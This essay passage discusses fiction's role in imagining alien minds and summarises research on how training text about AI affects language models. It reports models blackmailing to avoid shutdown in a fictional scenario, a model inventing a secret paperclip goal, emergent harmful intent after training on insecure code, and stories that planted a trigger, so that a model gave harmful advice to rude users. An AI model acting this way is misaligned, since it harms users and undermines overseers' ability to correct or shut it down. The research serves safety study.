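Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, complains in *Humans in Funny Suits* that most fictional aliens are too human, mainly in how they think. Even a creature of pure crystal is a human in a funny suit if it thinks like an English speaker of the late twentieth century. When he watched the 1960 film *Psycho*, its buttoned-up Americans seemed more alien to him than most aliens on television.

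Yudkowsky's explanation is that we predict other people by using our own brains as a model of theirs. To guess what an angry neighbour will do, we imagine being angry. This works well because human brains are so alike, but we can't use it to understand an emotion that no human has felt. An author can describe an alien with such an emotion, but neither the author nor the reader can feel it.

Plots add to the problem. Chorost made his hives so alien that he couldn't think why they and humans would want anything to do with each other, which left him without a story. War or trade would have supplied one, but species that fight or trade have to be alike enough to want the same things. He also realised that a brain made of insects would think much more slowly than a human one. He tried writing conversations at that speed, but they held up the action, so he gave up on strict accuracy.

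An easy way to avoid writing a human in a funny suit is to imagine a human with something removed. The Vulcans of *Star Trek* are roughly people who suppress their emotions, and scramblers are clever creatures without a self. The three predictions about advanced minds are made the same way, by removing our talk, our interest in the outside world or our intelligence. This doesn't make the predictions false, but a mind with a different history could differ from us in ways we couldn't describe by listing what it lacks. Yudkowsky's example of something truly alien is natural selection, which produces complicated machinery without feeling or wanting anything.

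### Why detail persuades

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, although every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension and so made the suspension easier to imagine.

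Stories about aliens work the same way. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a given civilisation will stop sending radio signals within a million years. If it stops, there is a 20% chance that it has withdrawn into a simulation, and if it has, a 10% chance that it runs the simulation near a black hole.

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| It stops sending signals | 30% |
| It stops because it has withdrawn into a simulation | 6% |
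| It stops because it has withdrawn into a simulation near a black hole | 0.6% |

The last version would make the best novel, but it is fifty times less likely than the first. So the details that De Smedt and De Cruz value for showing an idea's consequences also make the idea seem more probable than it is.

We may also neglect possibilities that make dull stories. For example, the Galaxy may be silent because life hardly ever begins. Few people would read a novel in which explorers visit a thousand dead planets, so we can easily name ten fictional civilisations that fell but hardly any fictional galaxies that were always empty. This difference reflects readers' tastes and isn't evidence about the real Galaxy.

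In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), Yudkowsky described the general mistake of treating fiction as evidence. People discussing AI often bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if the events in those films had happened and we could learn from them. Even people who know better may start from a film's scenario and adjust too little. A storyteller also has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to many.

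Fiction still belongs in the discussion. If Yudkowsky is right about how we predict other minds, someone who has never read a novel about aliens starts by imagining a person. *Solaris* at least makes her notice this, and a second novel with a different kind of alien may stop her from assuming that all aliens are like the one in *Solaris*. Similarly, De Brigard's reversal of Nozick's experience machine showed that people's answers to the original depended on more than a concern for reality.

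### Models that have read the stories

Stories can also change the minds we want to learn about, because language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers and essays about how AI might betray us.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model is like an author. To predict what comes next in a story, the model has to keep track of what the characters believe and want, so it learns to simulate many kinds of character. Further training then refines one of them, a helpful Assistant, and users mostly interact with this character.

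This would explain some odd behaviour. One version of Claude, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors". Another, which was running a vending business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It would also explain why a model that researchers trained to write insecure code began to say it wanted to harm people. Someone who secretly puts flaws into a program is probably malicious, so the model became more like such a character. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, since anyone might write insecure code on request.

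Marks and colleagues also wrote the start of a private reasoning passage for Claude Opus 4, with words about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is no evidence that the model had a secret goal, because the researchers had introduced the idea. But paperclips are the standard example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that the model's later training would have encouraged that goal. The model seems to have supplied the sort of secret that a fictional AI would have.

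They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers. The network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only to further them. AI researchers often draw this possibility as a shoggoth (a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction) wearing a friendly mask.

### Does reading about bad machines make a model worse?

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved badly in risky situations; in the other's, they behaved well. All four models then answered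 questions that offered a safe action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in only some of these questions.

| What the model read | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
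| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the first model did only slightly better than chance, and extra bad examples brought it to chance on the situations they covered. The good examples had a much larger effect, which persisted after further training as an assistant. When both models were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had read the good examples chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read only ordinary text. Oddly, after the same training, the model that had read extra bad examples also did better than the one that had read only ordinary text.

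These were small models answering multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same kind of documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither, then taught all three to reason through problems in mathematics and programming. On the original questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In realistic conversations, the first two mostly did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the copies had to carry out tasks, they showed no clear difference on average. Perhaps any text about AI misconduct, whether the AI in it behaves well or badly, makes the subject more prominent and so makes good behaviour easier to learn later.

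Anthropic's researchers are more confident that stories matter. Some of its models had resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what they predicted an AI in such a story would do, most likely based on science fiction they had learned from. In a related test, they behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI with good principles significantly reduced such misconduct. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, but we can't tell how much of that reduction came from the stories.

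Later training can easily undo such effects. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter based on fairness, then on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later favoured a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

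Language models can pick up habits from fictional characters who aren't machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking other people for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user was rude to it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. In other experiments, models picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. A model may therefore pick up more from a kind doctor in a novel than from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

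So stories can shape what a model does, though it is unclear how much they still affect a fully trained one. That is enough to weaken many inferences from language models to minds in general. Suppose a model threatens someone to avoid being shut down. It may do this because intelligent agents tend to protect themselves, or merely because it has absorbed our stories. If the threat is equally likely in both cases, it gives us no reason to prefer either explanation. The same goes for a model that seems reassuringly human. And if we ask a model to imagine an alien, it may combine ideas from existing fiction, such as Lem's novels and *Star Trek*.

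Removing the stories from training data is hard. Tice and colleagues' filtered model still made harmful choices 31% of the time on one set of questions, but its training data included plenty about people who lie and seize power. Changes that appear while a model trains on a task are more informative. For example, the grader's influence on o3 grew over a single training run, and stories from earlier training can't easily explain that growth. AlphaZero provides even better evidence because it was trained without any text, but that evidence is limited to board games.
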